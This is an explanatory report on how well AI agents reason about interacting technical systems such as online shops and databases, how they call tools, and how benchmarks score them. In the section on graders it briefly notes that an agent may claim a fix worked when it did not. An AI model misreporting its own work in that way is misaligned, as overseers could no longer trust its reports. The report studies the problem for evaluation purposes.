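# How well AI systems understand interacting technical systems and use tools

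## What interacting systems, tools and AI agents are

An interacting system is a set of parts in which a change in one alters how others behave, so nobody can judge the parts one at a time. Examples include data centres, factory networks and the clusters of computers on which companies train AI models. Engineers now give some of the work on such systems to AI agents. An agent is a language model, a program that reads and writes text, run in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. It acts through tools, which are other programs that can, for example, search a log file or restart a server.

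An agent can use its tools correctly and still misjudge the system they act on. For example, it can issue a correct restart command to a server that had nothing wrong with it. Researchers therefore measure both how well agents use tools and how well they work out how the parts of a system affect one another.

The subject matters because the same abilities serve research, maintenance, attack and defence. Someone who can trace how a fault spreads through a network can repair the network, and can also work out where to break it. A single model may now have all of these abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes the model as the state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

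### Faults and symptoms in an online shop

A small online shop might run on four programs. A web server receives customers' clicks and builds the pages. A database holds the permanent record of products and orders. A cache keeps copies of the most popular items in fast memory, so most requests never reach the database. A payment service charges the customer's card.

The web server needs the other programs to do its job, which engineers call a dependency. Because of dependencies, a failure in one program can cause errors in another. Suppose the payment service stops accepting connections. Its own log contains no errors, because no requests get in. The errors appear on the web server, whose calls fail, and the customer sees a broken checkout page. An engineer who looks for the program with the most errors will repair the wrong one.

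*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind in a demonstration shop. The network address of the inventory service no longer led to any running program, so the shopping cart's calls to it failed. The cart's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, and errors also appeared on the customer-facing pages. The inventory service reported no errors, and the only sign of trouble there was that its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. The lost connection to inventory was the root cause, the original fault that produced the visible symptoms.

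The cache can also fail in a worse way, by losing its contents and overloading the database. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a study of outages at Amazon, Google and other companies, gives the arithmetic. The database can handle 300 requests a second, and the cache answers 90% of requests. Only the other 10% reach the database, so the shop can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle.

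Two parts are tightly coupled when a change in one quickly affects the other and there is little slack to absorb it. At 3,000 requests a second, the cache and the database are very tightly coupled. At 200 a second, the database could handle the whole load alone, so losing the cache would do little more than slow the pages down. A diagram of the shop would look the same in both cases, which is one reason a diagram is not enough to predict how a system will behave.

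Often the cache doesn't fill up again and the shop doesn't recover. The web server refills the cache with whatever it fetches from the database, but an overloaded database responds too slowly. The web server stops waiting, so the item never reaches the cache, and the next request for it goes to the database again. This is feedback, in which an effect influences its own cause. Feedback can also damp a disturbance. When the database has spare capacity, each item it returns to the cache slightly reduces its load. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers, gives another example of harmful feedback. When one of several identical servers fails, its work moves to the others, which makes each of them more likely to fail.

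Delay, the time between a cause and its effect, makes feedback hard to anticipate. Huang and colleagues ran a database on three machines under a steady load of about 6,200 successful requests a second. Clients that got no answer within three seconds tried again, up to four times. They then cut the main machine's processing power by 80%. The database recovered from a nine-second cut but not from a ten-second one, after which attempted requests climbed to about 20,000 a second, most of them retries, and successful ones fell to about 600. The extra failures and retries appeared only in the last second of the slowdown. With roughly 30% less load, the same ten-second cut did no lasting harm.

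No part of that database was broken in the ordinary sense. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is typical, and that such failures occur when parts that stabilize themselves in isolation destabilize one another once connected. The paper simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, with clients that repeat any unanswered request every four steps. After a long enough surge, the backlog grew without limit even though customer demand had returned to normal, because the server was busy with repeats of requests it had already answered. Giving first attempts priority over repeats can remove the problem without new hardware. Huang and colleagues describe these failures as overload that sustains itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider that too narrow, and report an incident at a gaming platform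 where the number of active servers swung up and down instead. On either account, testing each part separately would not have revealed the problem.

### What counts as understanding

People disagree about whether a language model can understand anything. A narrower sense of the word avoids most of that argument, because an examiner can mark it. A person or an agent understands an interacting system to the extent that they can do five things, which the shop illustrates:

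- predict what the system will do (what happens if the cache empties at the busiest hour?);
- explain what it did (why did the shop stay down after the cache came back?);
- find a fault (which program failed first?);
- choose a change that works (would more retries help, or make things worse?);
- design a new system (build a shop that survives the loss of its cache).

Prediction is the easiest of these to test on its own. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds puzzle benchmarks for AI, tests it with small games that come without instructions. One of the abilities tested is "modeling", which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines as turning raw observations into a general model that can predict future states and outcomes.

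An agent can succeed at one of the five without succeeding at the others. It may name the faulty part for a bad reason. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, warn that a correct diagnosis may come from matching keywords, and they grade the evidence as well as the answer. Experienced people can also choose a bad change after studying a failure. Huang and colleagues describe how engineers at Spotify, after one outage, added detailed logging to the error-handling code to understand the load spikes and retries. In the next outage, the logging made every retry use more resources, and the extra load caused still more retries.

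Occupational researchers made a similar distinction long before language models. O\*NET, the US database of occupations, separates "systems skills" from "technical skills". According to O\*NET's *Browse by Transferable Skills*, people use systems skills to understand and improve systems at work, and technical skills to "design, set up, operate, and fix machines and systems at work". One systems skill, systems analysis, includes working out "how changes in conditions, operations, and the environment will affect outcomes". Another, systems evaluation, means identifying measures of a system's performance and the actions that would improve it. Technical skills include programming, installation, troubleshooting and technology design.

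The two groups of skills are distinct because a worker can have one without the other. A technician may restart the shop's database correctly but miss the loop through the cache that overloads it again within seconds, while an analyst who sees the loop may be unable to write the configuration that breaks it. The five tests need both kinds of skill. Prediction is close to systems analysis. Fault-finding falls under troubleshooting, which O\*NET counts as technical, although in the inventory case the technical skill of reading a log was of little use without an idea of which program calls which.

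An earlier edition of O*NET applied systems skills to "socio-technical systems", meaning people and machines together. The term fits the shop, since about half of the triggers that Huang and colleagues found in real outages directly involved people in some way, such as through a rushed release or a faulty setting.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, keeps its history and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

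The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the service that runs the model, which breaks the text into tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and companies charge for model use by the token. The model then produces new tokens, which form either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message. Some tools come from outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to agents.

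In the inventory case, Bi and colleagues gave a model a harness with tools to list files, read their layout and query the records. The model first found out which tables existed. At step 12 it counted failed calls for each service, and the cart stood out. At step 14 it searched the error logs and found 1,291 lines in which the cart's connections to inventory had failed, so it checked inventory's own traffic, which had dropped to nothing. One of its queries contained an error, which it corrected after reading the error message. It named inventory at step 31, its last. The model chose its queries as it went, based on what the previous ones had returned.

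The prompt grows with every round, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. But a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. What the harness keeps can therefore change what the model is able to do.

The effect on scores can be large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for the model GPT-5.6 Sol to two settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that turned on compaction. ARC Prize then tested the newer GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses at the same level of reasoning effort. It scored 62.7% in one that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning and compacted the history.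 Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The first is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same plain harness, but the second is closer to what a customer gets.

More elaborate harnesses are not always better. Bi and colleagues compared published agents, whose designers had fixed some of the steps, with simple harnesses that either let the model decide how to investigate or gave it all the evidence at once. Averaged over three mid-priced models, the simple harnesses named the right part first in 65–77% of cases and the published agents in 16–53%. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the fixed steps caused the lower scores, because they did not remove those steps from one agent and rerun it.

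### How a benchmark turns runs into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and whatever scores it a grader. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. It can check the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state in which the agent left the system. The difference matters for agents that act, because an agent may write that checkout is working again when it isn't. A grader that checks the outcome will place a test order and see whether it arrives in the database.

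For fault-finding, the benchmark's builders need to know the right answer, and the usual way to know it is to break the system on purpose. Cai and colleagues did this 400 times to a demonstration shop with a database and a cache, slowing its network, filling its disks and releasing faulty code. They then combined four marks into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (0.4 × location + 0.4 × type + 0.1 × evidence + 0.1 × efficiency)

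Location is the share of cases in which the agent names the right part, and type is the share in which it names the right kind of fault. Evidence is the share of the expected clues that appear in its reasoning. Efficiency rewards short reasoning, with full marks for an average of five steps or fewer and about 37% of them for an average of ten. Suppose an agent gets the location right in 80% of cases and the type in 60%, cites half the clues and averages ten steps. It scores 32 + 24 + 5 + 3.7, or about 65. The benchmark's builders aimed to reward sound reasoning, but with these weights an agent that cited none of the expected clues could still score 90.

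Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the grader marked it as a failure. When a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the company advises suspecting a problem with the task first.

The same agent can also pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bi and colleagues ran one of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, through the same 90 cases three times in the Codex harness, and it scored 62%, 69% and 76%. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs scored within about a point of each other. A ten-point gap between two weak models, each tested once, may therefore be due entirely to chance.

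An average success rate can also be the wrong measure to report for work on a live system. Some benchmarks instead report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^3 of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

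## How AI agents choose and call tools

An agent can go wrong at any step between reading a request and writing its answer, and an overall pass rate doesn't show where, so it helps to follow one request all the way through. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) includes one from a tool-use benchmark built at Scale AI. The user is studying how well advertising works and wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on ad controls. The user also wants to know when the campaign with the highest engagement rate started and which locality it covered, counting only campaigns in an in-house advertising database that began between 2015 and 2023. The request doesn't name any tools or give the database's location.

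### One request, step by step

The harness first gives the model a description of every tool it may use. Each description contains the tool's name, a short explanation of what it does, and a schema that lists its inputs and their types, such as number or date. The tools here included ones for searching a research archive and a store of saved facts, and for querying databases in Notion, a workplace app.

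The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024, lets an agent use tools from different programs in the same way. It specifies how an agent finds a server (a program that offers tools), lists the server's tools, passes inputs of the right type and receives results. Whoever writes the server decides how to word the tool descriptions and how to split the work among the tools.

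The model then chooses a tool and fills in its inputs. In one recorded run the first call, slightly simplified, looked like this:

```json
{
  "name": "arxiv_search_papers",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "Jane Castleman ad control effectiveness ad locality 2024"
  }
}
```

Software can automatically check whether the tool named in such a call exists, whether the inputs fit the schema, and whether the call runs without an error. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured all three for 20 models from 2025 and earlier, on 104 tasks, each with more than 100 unneeded tools available. GPT-5 always named a tool that existed, its inputs fitted the schema in 99.3% of calls, and 99.1% of its calls ran without an error. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the three rates were still 96.1%, 89.4% and 90.9%.

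The gap was much wider in planning. A judge model scored each agent from 0 to 1 on how well it respected the dependencies between calls. GPT-5 got 0.65 and the small Llama model got 0.22. By 2025, then, strong models seldom wrote malformed calls but had more trouble choosing the right ones.

The advertising request is an example of a wrong choice. The model GLM 4.5 found the abstract with its first call. It then searched the store of saved facts for the campaigns, found only records about a construction company, read the whole store, and told the user that it couldn't find the data. The campaigns were in Notion, and the model had Notion's tools available. Every call ran properly, so no automatic check would have raised an error. To detect a failure like this, a grader has to know the right answer or read the record of calls. The agent did have a clue, because the construction records suggested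 that the advertising data was somewhere else.

GPT-5 looked in Notion, sorted the campaigns by engagement rate and checked their start dates. It still had to combine these results correctly, because three campaigns tied for first at 15%. GPT-5 reported the one that started earliest and listed the other two. An agent that took only the top row of the sorted table would have given a confident answer that omitted two campaigns.

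Agents also have to call tools in the right order. The paper search and the campaign query could have run at the same time, but many calls need something that an earlier call returns, such as a customer's number. An agent that makes such a call too early will see it fail, and an agent that waits for a result it doesn't need wastes time. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *PeakBench*, built 300 workflows from about 1,200 tools and found the true dependencies by running the steps in different orders and checking which orders failed.

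Independent tool calls can still interfere with each other when they share a machine. Two calls that each need six gigabytes of memory will overload an eight-gigabyte machine if they run at the same time. Chen and colleagues found that models that were good at working out the order of calls were not reliably good at scheduling them within a machine's limits. Telling the models what resources each tool uses reduced overloads, though the size of the reduction varied by model.

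### From single calls to real servers

The earliest work dealt with tool calls one at a time. Toolformer, a 2023 model from Meta, learned to insert calls to tools such as a calculator into its own text. Gorilla, from the same year, learned to write calls to machine-learning libraries. Gorilla's developers then started the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which at first mainly scored whether a model wrote the right call for a request and later added longer exchanges.

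τ-bench, released in 2024, made the setting less static. The agent talks with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, and its calls change records in a database. The grader compares the final records with the correct ones, and the benchmark also reports how often an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. In 2025 researchers moved to real servers. MCP-Universe set 231 tasks on 11 of them, and LiveMCP-101 set 101 requests that each needed several tools. The MCP-Universe work also identified unfamiliar tools as a particular difficulty, which is why MCP-Atlas deliberately offers tools that a task doesn't need.

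MCP-Atlas is larger than these, with 1,000 tasks written by people and 36 real servers that provide 220 tools. A typical task takes three to six calls, nearly always to more than one server, and in about a third of the tasks the right next call depends on an earlier result. The prompts avoid naming tools or servers. For each task the agent sees 10 to 25 tools and needs three to seven of them. Most of the others come from the same servers as the useful tools, so an agent may have to choose between a map tool that measures distances and one that looks up coordinates. Scale AI keeps half of the tasks private to make it harder for developers to train on them.

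Bandi and colleagues score an answer by splitting the correct answer into separate factual claims. A judge model gives each claim 1 if the agent's answer contains it, 0.5 if it contains part of it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's coverage is the average of these scores, and the answer passes if its coverage is at least 75%. The advertising request has five claims. GLM 4.5 included the two claims about the paper but none of the three about the campaigns, so its coverage was 40% and it failed. GPT-5 included all five. An answer to this request could still pass with 80% coverage if it left out one claim entirely. The ranking of models remained stable with thresholds of 65% and 85%.

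The judge is less reliable than the threshold. On a sample of 100 tasks, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 78% of the time.

In the first published scores, from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 54.1% and GPT-5 with 44.5%. In April 2026 Scale AI updated the judge, let the harness retry when a tool failed temporarily, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 69.8% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 70.3%. Most or all of that gain must have come from the new test conditions, since Scale AI had already tested both models.

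Under the newer scoring, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gets 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 gets 85.8%. Each figure is uncertain by about two points, so the order of the three is not settled. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, gets 82.3%. The leaderboard lists no model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family. The best listed model's failure rate has fallen from about 30% to about 12% since the benchmark's first generation of models. With so few failures left, the judge's mistakes could account for a noticeable share of them.

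Bandi and colleagues also had a judge model assign each failed task to its main cause. These are the averages over the 13 models in the original test:

| Main cause | Share of failed tasks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 56.7% | Called no tool at all (36.0%), gave wrong inputs (14.2%), left out calls (6.5%) |
| Understanding of the task | 30.3% | Stopped partway (25.8%), skipped steps (3.0%), misread the task (1.5%) |
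| Final answer | 8.5% | Made the right calls but drew a wrong conclusion |
| Reasoning | 4.5% | Used flawed logic about results or conditions |

The two most common failures were failing to start and stopping too soon. Wrong inputs were a distant third, but they mattered more in finance and coding, where a call may need an exact ticker symbol or command. These averages include several weak models, and the mix of failures changes as models improve. For Claude Opus 4.5, errors in tool use caused 47.5% of failures and misunderstanding the task caused 36%. Scale AI has not published this breakdown for the current leading models.

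Because MCP-Atlas uses real services, its tasks only require the agent to read information, never to send a message, change a record or restart a server. A score of 88% is therefore good evidence that a model can find and combine facts across unfamiliar tools, but much weaker evidence of how well it would perform on tasks where a wrong call does damage.

### When the tools change

Most benchmarks keep the set of tools fixed, but engineers who run real systems keep adding to it. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding tools. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of business workflows and one of varied computer work, and released the tools in stages, starting with those that the most tasks needed. Each task entered the test as soon as all its tools were available. They then ran it again at every later stage, using the same model and a fresh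 agent with no memory. They never removed a tool, so later agents still had all the tools they needed.

In Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents failed some tasks that they had solved when they had fewer tools. The researchers call this harness-induced forgetting, because the model itself is unchanged. The paper reports a 12.1% drop in performance when tools are added, and a 46.4% drop when the additions are specialist agents to which a lead agent can hand work. The project page gives 34.7% as the largest drop, also for specialist agents, so the exact size of that loss is uncertain.

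An agent can do better when it sees more tools than a task requires. When Ke and colleagues gave GPT-5 exactly the tools that each business task required, it passed 26.0% of the tasks. With the whole catalogue it passed 30.2%, though it used nearly three times as many tokens. The extra tools gave it other ways to reach the goal, but also more to search through. The average pass rate can rise even when an agent starts failing some tasks it used to pass, so a team that adds tools would need to retest each old task to notice.

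Letting agents learn from experience helped in some settings. The best method, which stored lessons from earlier runs, raised the pass rate on business tasks to 38.6%. On the other benchmark, most such methods either didn't improve performance or made it worse. Two methods there protected performance on old tasks but lowered it on newly introduced ones, by 28.5% and 11.1%.

Engineers can also change how tools are described and divided without adding new abilities. A shop might offer one tool to change an order and another to cancel it. It might instead offer a single order tool with an input for the action, or require the agent to open a transaction, write each detail separately and then commit the change. All three designs can make the same changes to the database.

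Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, compared 32 such designs on 2,748 identical tasks, after running reference solutions to check that every design led to the same actions. They tested nine open-weight models on all of the designs, and two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13. Success ranged from complete failure to 97% depending on the model and the design. The designs were not equally risky:

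- Merging all the tools in a subject area into one lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points, while splitting tools into narrower ones did little harm.
- Deleting the written explanations barely mattered, though the tools kept informative names. (Explanations that are wrong can do more damage than missing ones.)
- Requiring several dependent calls for one action, as in the transaction design, brought many older models close to zero.
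- The two newer models coped better with dependent calls, but their success still varied by 32 points, and they did worst with designs that showed them a long list of tools.

Some of the failures came from how the models wrote the call. When the researchers accepted calls in the wrong form and carried out the action that the model evidently meant, older models did much better on merged tools. They had often chosen the right action but used the name of the original tool, which no longer existed. For some designs, a brief instruction helped. One sentence explaining how to call the merged tools raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 36% to 64%. Training on a mixture of designs raised it to 79%, but the gains didn't extend to kinds of redesign not included in the training.

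The effect also appears on established benchmarks. When the team rewrote the tools of the Berkeley leaderboard, MCP-Atlas and a third benchmark, the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored between 26 and 67 points lower on designs with merged tools. Any score on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how its builders divided up the tools. A company choosing between designs can find out which suits its model with fairly little testing. About 100 sample tasks per design ranked the designs nearly as well as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.81.

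A related bias appears when an agent can choose among several tools that do the same job. *BiasBusters* (2025) reports that models favour some of these tools over others, which can raise costs and send business to one supplier for no good reason. The models could write brief reasoning before choosing, but they often gave no explicit reason for their choice. The test used artificial requests in English and tools from a single marketplace, so it shows that the bias exists but not how common it is in ordinary use.

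### Wasted calls

Two agents can reach the same answer with very different amounts of work. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues measured this in November 2026 for 27 models on 191 tasks, such as checking expense claims against receipts and company rules. All the models worked in the same harness with the same 27 tools.

To decide which calls were useful, three people first solved each task independently. The researchers then drew up a graph of the facts and intermediate results that a solution may need, with a test for each one. A call counts as effective if it is the first to establish one of these facts, or if it prepares the way for a call that does, for instance by writing a script that a later call runs. For each successful run,

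effective share = effective calls ÷ all calls

Submitting the final answer doesn't count as a tool call. The measure doesn't require a fixed sequence of calls, so an agent gets the same credit whether it looks at a receipt directly or runs a program to extract the text.

On the 148 routine tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 93% of the time, made about 15 calls per task, and had an effective share of 82%. On the 43 tasks that required it to work out a strategy, it succeeded 65% of the time, made about 26 calls per task, and had an effective share of 52%. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved as many of the strategy tasks but made about 62 calls per task, with an effective share of 34%. All 27 models had a lower effective share on the strategy tasks than on the routine tasks.

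In one comparison of two models from the same company, the stronger model made 4.6 fewer tool calls per task than the weaker one on tasks that both had solved. Calls that ran properly but produced no new information made up 82% of the difference, while repeated or failed calls made up only 8%. A monitor that counted error messages would therefore miss most of the wasted calls.

The number of calls is also a poor guide to token use. A model can issue several calls in one round, before it sees any results, and the number of rounds was a better predictor for all 27 models. Because the prompt grows with every round, later rounds use more tokens than earlier ones. In the typical model, token use grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.67, so twice as many rounds used about 3.2 times as many tokens. Failed runs took about twice as many rounds as successful ones and used many more tokens.

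Three models that audited the same 32 receipts all got the right answer but organised the work differently. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the images into four sheets and finished in 14 calls over 12 rounds. GPT-6.1 Terra read each receipt with a separate call but issued those 32 calls in two rounds, and it made 50 calls over 9 rounds in total. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 85 calls over 58 rounds.

A call scored as ineffective can still be useful. An agent that reads a blurred receipt twice to confirm the amount gets no credit for the second reading, and a graph drawn in advance can omit a line of investigation worth trying. The 52% for GPT-6 Astra is therefore best taken as a low estimate of how much of its work was useful. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are more reliable, because the same omissions affect all of them.

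### Correct answers after invalid calls

An agent may also reach the right result after making calls that could not work. Suppose an agent tries to delete a contact without knowing the contact's identifier. The tool rejects the call, so the agent looks up the identifier and then deletes the contact. A grader that checks only the final address book would count this as a success.

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, propose checking the whole sequence. A prefix is the first few calls of a run, up to any chosen point. It is executable if every call in it uses an available tool, has valid inputs, meets the tool's conditions at that moment, and relies only on information that the agent already has. The researchers record the position of the first invalid call, and the share of runs that contain none. They then divide success into two parts:

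success rate = (q × s) + ((1 − q) × r)

Here q is the share of runs with no invalid call, s is the success rate among those runs, and r is the success rate among runs with an invalid call. The overall success rate can be much higher than q. In 200 runs on tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, an agent built on Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight model, had only 10 runs with no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded, so more than nine in ten successes came after an invalid call. In this example q is 5%, while the overall success rate is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.73, or 74%.

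That agent was following a plan it had written in advance, which nobody had checked. With the same setup, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 94% of runs, but only 47% of runs had no invalid calls. When a second model first checked the plan for missing tools, wrong inputs and unmet conditions, the share of runs with no invalid calls rose to 94%. The success rate stayed at 94%, so it would not show this improvement on its own.

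A rejected call in a test environment wastes only some time and tokens, but on a live system, earlier calls in the same sequence may already have taken effect. An agent that charges a customer's card before discovering that it can't change the order has a charge to undo, even if it eventually completes the task. Checking that calls are valid also misses some errors, since a valid call can still cancel the wrong customer's order.

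Checking plans in advance did not always help. Rezaeian and colleagues repeated the test on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the agent talks with a simulated customer. With GPT-5.4, the simple agent that worked without a plan had the highest share of fully valid runs, at 95%. In a separate comparison, checking the plan changed the share of fully valid runs by 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task. The researchers suggest that a customer's replies can make a plan out of date before the agent has carried it out, but they didn't test that explanation.

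## Working out how a system behaves

An agent can work out how a system behaves from a description, such as a manual or an engineer's account. It can also experiment by changing something and seeing what happens. Models became good at working from descriptions before they became good at experimenting, and researchers test the two abilities with different benchmarks.

### Stocks, flows and delays

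System dynamics, a field that Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s, describes a changing system in terms of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that can build up or run down, such as the water in a bath or the requests waiting at a server. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. In any such system,

change in a stock per second = inflow − outflow

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 90. Its capacity then falls to 60 for 10 seconds, so a queue grows by 30 requests a second and reaches 300. When the capacity returns, new requests still arrive at 90 a second, so the queue shrinks by only 10 a second and delays continue for another 30 seconds.

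The same arithmetic works for any slowdown of this kind:

recovery time = length of slowdown × (arrivals − reduced capacity) ÷ (normal capacity − arrivals)

Recovery time depends heavily on how much spare capacity the server normally has. If 99 requests arrived each second instead of 90, the same slowdown would leave 390 requests in the queue, which would then shrink by one a second. This 10% increase in load would make recovery take 13 times as long, or six and a half minutes.

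This delay makes the cause hard to see. An engineer who checks the server 20 seconds after its capacity returns will find a healthy machine with 100 requests waiting. Feedback can make the backlog worse. A request that arrives just as the capacity returns waits three seconds behind 300 others. If customers' browsers give up sooner and resend their requests, the repeats add to the inflow. Once the repeats exceed 10 a second, the queue grows even though the server has recovered. The overload in Huang and colleagues' database experiment persisted in this way.

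Educated people often get such problems wrong. In *Bathtub Dynamics* (2000), Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave students at MIT's business school graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bath, and asked them to draw the amount of water in it over time. Many drew the wrong curve, although the task needs little more than addition and subtraction. A common mistake is to give the amount of water the same shape as the flow. The same mistake in the server example would be to expect the queue to vanish as soon as the capacity returns.

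### Turning a description into a diagram

Before calculating anything, people who study a system often draw a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show which quantities affect which. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. In the server example, a longer queue means longer waits (plus), longer waits mean more repeated requests (plus), and more repeated requests mean a longer queue (plus). A loop amplifies a change if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and damps the change if the number is odd, as when customers see a long wait and leave.

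The signs can be confusing because an arrow with a plus sign also applies when both quantities fall. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on drawing these diagrams from text and following instructions about them. GPT-4o found every causal link but had trouble with the plus sign when the text described a decrease. The best model, a preview of GPT-4.5, scored 92.9%.

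*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used a broader set of 53 tests. A program compared each model's diagram with the correct one and passed the model's diagram only if the names, directions and signs all matched, so a sensible diagram that used a different name for one quantity would fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 47 tests (89%), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 45, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 44 each. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, passed 41.

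Most of these models could read a description and draw it as a diagram. On the 24 tests of this skill alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes and Kimi K2.5 made one. The models differed much more at updating a diagram. In eight tests, the model received an existing diagram and a passage describing additions, and had to keep every old link. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all eight, Kimi K2.5 passed one, and Qwen 3.5 passed none. The open-weight models typically dropped old links and invented new ones to close loops that the passage only suggested. This is a serious weakness for maintenance work, where the system changes often but most of it stays the same each time.

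Three further tests covered indirect causes, and no model passed all three, though three tests are too few to support a ranking.

Leitch also tested AI models as tutors that discuss a system dynamics model with its builder, but reports these scores only for open-weight models running on a desktop computer. In their best configurations, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave suitable advice on the next step in every test. They explained the feedback correctly in 67% of tests and found errors in the system dynamics model's equations in 50%. The error-finding prompts were 80,000 to 146,000 tokens long, and some configurations ran out of memory and crashed, so the lowest scores on that task partly reflect the computer's limited memory.

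### Models in a graduate exam

A causal loop diagram contains no quantities, so it cannot show how long a slowdown has to last before it causes lasting trouble. Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, tested models on questions that need amounts and times as well. They gave three models the midterm and final exams from a course at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, with a single line of instruction. Yücel, who taught the course, marked the answers and compared them with those of the 28 students. The exams had a maximum of 100 marks:

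| | Midterm | Final |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 78 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 | 76 | 76 |
| DeepSeek | 60 | 67 |
| Average student | 67 | 59 |

ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 were better than the average student but not among the best. They placed between 8th and 13th out of 31, counting the models as candidates. (DeepSeek's marks on the five midterm questions add up to about 54 under the exam's own weights, not the reported 60.)

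For example, one midterm question described a forest where 75% of mature trees produce seeds each year. Those trees produce 800 seeds each on average, and one seed in 10,000 becomes a young tree. Young trees take 10 years to mature, and mature trees live for another 20. Each mature tree therefore adds an average of 0.75 × 800 ÷ 10,000 = 0.06 young trees a year, or 1.2 over its life, so the forest grows in the long run. The forest starts with 1,000 young trees and 3,000 mature ones. In the first year, about 100 young trees mature and 150 mature trees die, so the number of mature trees falls before it rises. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 each scored 76% on this question, which also asked for diagrams, while the students averaged 58%.

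The models did worst when they had to draw. On a question much like Sweeney and Sterman's, which gave the flows and asked for a graph of the stock, the students averaged 91%, while ChatGPT 5.2 got 80%, Gemini 3 got 60% and DeepSeek got 13%. The models tended to describe the curve in words, and Çetiner and colleagues found most of the descriptions reasonable, so the low marks are weak evidence that the models misunderstood how stocks accumulate. The other results are also weak evidence because they rest on one teacher's marks on two exams, but they suggest that strong models could reason about delays and accumulation about as well as a trained student.

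### Why experiments tell an agent more than watching

Often nobody has written an accurate description of a system, so an agent has to study the system itself to learn how it behaves. Reading the system's records may not be enough, because they can be misleading.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a slow database causes errors in an online shop. Half of all hours are busy. In busy hours, the database is slow 90% of the time and errors appear 80% of the time. In quiet hours, each happens 10% of the time. The errors come from an overworked web server and have nothing to do with the database. But if the engineer reads the records, they will find errors in 73% of the hours when the database was slow and 17% of the others, and will probably blame the database.

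Now suppose the engineer tosses a coin each hour and slows the database on heads. About half of the hours will be busy whether the coin lands heads or tails, so errors will appear in 45% of the hours in each group. The experiment correctly shows that slowing the database doesn't cause the errors, because the coin toss is unrelated to how busy the shop is. In the records, the database's slowness was related to it.

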